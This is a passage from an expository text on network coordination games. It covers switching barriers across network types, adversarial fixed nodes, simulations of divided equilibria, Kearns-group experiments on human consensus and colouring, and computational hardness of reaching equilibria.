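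With q = 0.4, a block of s adopters on a ring has 2 links to the others, and we subtract 0.4s. The maximum is 1.6, at s = 1, so the barrier is 1.6 whatever the ring's length. In a complete network of ten nodes, s adopters have s(10 − s) links to the others, and we subtract 1.8s. The barrier is then 16.8, reached at s = 4. If e^(2β × barrier) is 100 for the ring, it is about 10²¹ for the complete network with the same β.

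| Network with n nodes | Barrier as n grows |
|---|---|
| links only between nearby points on a line, on a plane or in space | stays below a fixed limit |
| grid with random shortcuts, long ones rare | at least of order log n/log log n |
| grid with random shortcuts, long ones common | at least proportional to n |
| random network, k neighbours per node (k at least 3) | at least proportional to n |
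| complete network | proportional to n² |

The first row holds for any advantage of the new colour, however small. The next three assume that the advantage is not too large. In a random network with three neighbours per node, for example, v must be below 2. These random networks take a time exponential in n to change even though their neighbourhoods are very small, whereas Ellison had attributed fast change to small neighbourhoods. The speed of change depends on whether the new colour can grow as a compact patch with a short border.

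Such a patch can grow even where contagion is impossible. On a square grid with q between ¼ and ½, a rectangle of the new colour cannot expand by best responses, since each node next to a side has only one neighbour in the rectangle. But if one of these nodes switches by mistake, the nodes on either side of it have two neighbours of the new colour and switch too, and this continues along the side until the new row is complete. Large rectangles usually gain rows faster than they lose them to errors at their corners.

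### Stubborn and hostile nodes

Keith Paarporn, Mahnoosh Alizadeh and Jason Marden compare two kinds of deliberate attack in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*. A match is worth 1 + α on colour x and 1 on colour y. An adversary can either give every node one fake neighbour whose colour never changes, or fix the colours of some nodes. A system operator can respond only by making the nodes treat a match on x as worth 1 + a instead of 1 + α. The nodes then revise their colours as in the previous model, with very rare errors.

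Inflating a protects the network from fake neighbours, but it makes fixed nodes more harmful. Suppose α = ¼ and a node has one neighbour fixed on x and two fixed on y. Choosing y gives a total payoff of 4 and choosing x only 2.5. If a is above 1, the node counts its one match on x as worth more than two on y and chooses x. In general, with a above α, fixed nodes can destroy up to a share 1 − (1 + α)/(1 + a) of the best total payoff. The worst losses over all connected networks, for α = ¼, are:

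| Operator's choice of a | Fake neighbours | Fixed nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, the true value | 60% | 0% |
| just above 1½ | 0% | 50% |
| one of these two, each with probability ½ | 30% | 25% |

Drawing a at random helps because the adversary must choose its targets without knowing which value the nodes will use. The last row shows average losses.

Two small influences can also keep a network divided together even if neither does so alone. Arditti and colleagues give an example with five nodes and one-way links. A bonus of 1 for red at node 2 does not create a divided equilibrium, and neither does a bonus of 1 for blue at node 5. With both bonuses, nodes 1, 2 and 3 can stay red while 4 and 5 stay blue. Arditti and colleagues also let bonuses change over time within known limits. They prove that the network must reach consensus at some point, from every starting state, exactly when every division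 into two groups contains a node that would gain by switching even with the largest permitted bonus for its current colour.

### How often simulated networks end divided

In these models the two colours usually differ in value. When all colours are equally good, neither contagion nor errors favour one over another, and the question is whether the players end up agreeing at all. McAlister and Fefferman studied this question in *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*. To test whether equilibria exist, they first listed every equilibrium on each of the 996 connected networks with at most seven nodes.

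| Nodes | Connected networks | With a divided equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 6 | 112 | 64 |
| 7 | 853 | 534 |

The rows add up to 608 networks, or 61%. McAlister and Fefferman give a total of 597, which does not match their counts by size. One seven-node network has nine divided equilibria.

Simulations on 10,000 random networks, each run from 500 random starting colourings, tested which equilibria players reach. All nodes updated at once, and a node kept its colour in a tie. The share of runs that ended in consensus rose with the average number of neighbours. Networks of different sizes gave similar results when they had the same average number of neighbours, but not when they had the same share of all possible links. This fits the fact that each node responds only to its neighbours.

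A second simulation covered a wider range of random networks, with 619,129 runs on connected ones. More than 99% of these ended in an equilibrium, and 3,330 ended with the nodes alternating between two colourings. No run produced a longer cycle, and McAlister and Fefferman conjecture that none is possible as long as no node is ever indifferent. Their conjecture follows from the theorem on simultaneous moves that Poljak and Sůra published in 1983.

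The proportion of networks with a divided equilibrium rises as the number of nodes increases from four to seven, even though random starts on larger networks with enough links almost always lead to consensus.

### Experiments in which people had to agree

Michael Kearns and his group at the University of Pennsylvania tested people instead of simulated players. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), by Kearns, Judd and colleagues, reports 81 games with the same 36 students. Each student controlled one node of a network with about 101 links, could switch between red and blue at any time, and saw only the colours of neighbouring nodes and a rough progress bar. The students earned money only if all 36 agreed on a colour within one minute. Some earned more for agreeing on red and others for agreeing on blue. Students with a weak preference earned $1.25 for their preferred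 colour and $0.75 for the other, while those with a strong preference earned $1.50 and $0.50.

Unlike a game that pays for each matching neighbour, this one paid nothing to a student who matched every neighbour if anyone elsewhere in the network disagreed. In the one-minute game, any colouring with at least two students choosing each colour is an equilibrium, since no student can create unanimity alone. Of the 2³⁶ colourings, about 69 billion, only the 72 with a single dissenter are not equilibria. Equilibrium alone therefore predicts almost nothing here, and the experiment tests which consensus people reach and how fast.

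They reached one in 55 of the 81 games, after 44 seconds on average.

| Condition | Games solved |
|---|---|
| two camps of 18, links placed at random | 11 of 27 |
| two camps of 18, a few nodes with very many links | 20 of 27 |
| a minority of 6, 9 or 14 that held the best-connected nodes | 24 of 27 |
| weak preferences on both sides | 19 of 27 |
| strong preferences on both sides | 14 of 27 |
| strong preferences on one side, weak on the other | 22 of 27 |

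The first three rows divide the games by network and the last three divide the same games by payment.

All 24 solved games with a well-connected minority ended in the minority's colour. If we treat the preferences as bonuses in a matching game, the long-run theory of errors predicts the majority's colour whenever both sides' preferences are equally strong. Agreement on either colour matches every link, so the majority's colour, which earns more bonuses, has the higher potential. In a one-minute game, the position of the nodes mattered more. The students first moved towards the majority's colour, then switched to the minority's under the influence of the hubs, which many others could see.

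Results from the games with camps of 18 students each give some support to the theory of cohesive groups. When most links ran between the camps, students solved 14 of 18 games. When most links ran inside the camps, or links inside and between camps were equally common, they solved 17 of 36. A student with mostly like-minded neighbours has little reason to switch.

Kearns and colleagues also reproduced some of this behaviour with a simple rule. A simulated player picks a colour with probability proportional to the payment it would bring times the share of neighbours who have it. The time simulated players needed in each game had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' time. Students who held out for their preferred colour while most neighbours had the other one earned more on average, but nobody held out all the time. The highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55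 solved games.

### The same networks with opposite tasks

A year later, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students two opposite tasks on the same networks. In the consensus games, all the students had to choose the same colour out of nine. In the colouring games, linked nodes had to have different colours, and students had only the fewest colours that made this possible. Each student earned $2 if the whole group succeeded within three minutes and nothing otherwise.

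Each network started as a chain of six groups of six nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and one link between successive groups. For each of six probabilities from 0 to 1, Judd and colleagues made three networks by moving each link inside the groups to a random place with that probability. The students solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games. More random links made consensus faster and colouring slower. The same pattern appeared in a simulation where nodes chose the colour with the fewest immediate conflicts.

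In a game that pays per matching neighbour, players on the original chain can get stuck without reaching consensus. If each group has agreed on a single colour, every node matches its five group members and has at most two neighbours outside, so nobody gains by switching. There are 9⁶ = 531,441 colourings of this kind, and all but the nine consensuses are divided equilibria. The students quickly came close to such a colouring, with each group mostly agreed and only two or three colours left, and a long contest between groups followed. But they were paid for global agreement, so a group had a reason to give up its colour, and they solved two of the three games on the unaltered chain. The third was the only consensus game that failed. Near the middle of that game, most students had blue and one group held out with orange. The group then gave in, but by that time orange had begun to spread to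 the others.

Random links helped the students reach a consensus faster, but in Montanari and Saberi's model they make an existing consensus harder to replace. The two results concern different starting points. The students began with scattered colours and could agree on any of them, and long links helped them find out what the rest of the network was doing. Montanari and Saberi start from the worst case, such as a consensus on the inferior colour, and ask how long the better colour takes to replace it.

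Other experiments have also paid for agreement across the whole network. In *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*, 16 participants in two factions with opposite preferences had to agree on red or blue. The experimenters varied the distance between the two factions' leaders from one to four links, but placing them closer together did not make consensus easier. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, some players could choose their links. Each player had a preferred colour and got an extra $0.50 if the whole network adopted it. Players tended to avoid links to those who already agreed with them, which kept the network from splitting into camps. If they had been paid for each matching neighbour instead, they would have had a reason to seek such links.

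Errors can also help when agents must differ from their neighbours. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* shows that simple programs, each responding only to its neighbours, can solve colouring problems without human participants if some of their choices are random. The programs get stuck with too little randomness and never settle with too much.

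### What worst-case hardness means for real groups

Deciding whether a network has a colouring in which all linked nodes differ is NP-complete for three or more colours, while a consensus is trivial to find. Yet the students in the 2010 experiment did slightly better at colouring than at consensus, and on the most clustered networks they were faster at it. Worst-case hardness describes how the work grows on the most difficult networks as their size increases, so it does not determine which of two tasks is harder for 36 people on a particular network.

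The experiments do not test the hardness results for coordination games either. Those results need either one-way links with at least three colours and different lists of allowed colours for different players, or two-way links with weights of very different sizes. The experiments used two-way links and let everyone choose every colour. If the students in the 2009 games had each tried to match as many neighbours as possible, any sequence of profitable moves would have ended after at most about 100 moves.

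A real group can still run into these limits even if its members work locally, because a computer can simulate any simple rule they use to revise their choices. Suppose some such rule always led to an equilibrium, on every one-way network that has one, within a number of moves polynomial in the network's size. A computer could then decide whether an equilibrium exists by simulating the rule for that many moves and checking the result, so every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time.

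Agents' errors do not remove the difficulty. When errors are rare, a network with two-way links ends up in the colouring with the highest potential. If some nodes have fixed colours and there are at least three colours, finding that colouring is NP-hard, because it requires cutting as few links as possible to separate the fixed nodes. The process must therefore be slow on some networks, unless NP-hard problems are much easier than researchers believe.

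Agents can also be slow to coordinate even when the problem is computationally easy. In a large random network where everyone has the inferior colour, a planner could see at once that all should switch, but nodes that respond only to their neighbours may take time exponential in the network's size to do so.

The practical problem for a group on one-way links may be that its members cannot tell whether the group will settle, or even whether it can. In the networks built from logical formulas, most of the group could look settled while a few nodes keep switching. A member who sees only its neighbours cannot know whether the switching will stop after a few more moves, could stop only if some indifferent node chose differently, or will go on forever because the network has no equilibrium.
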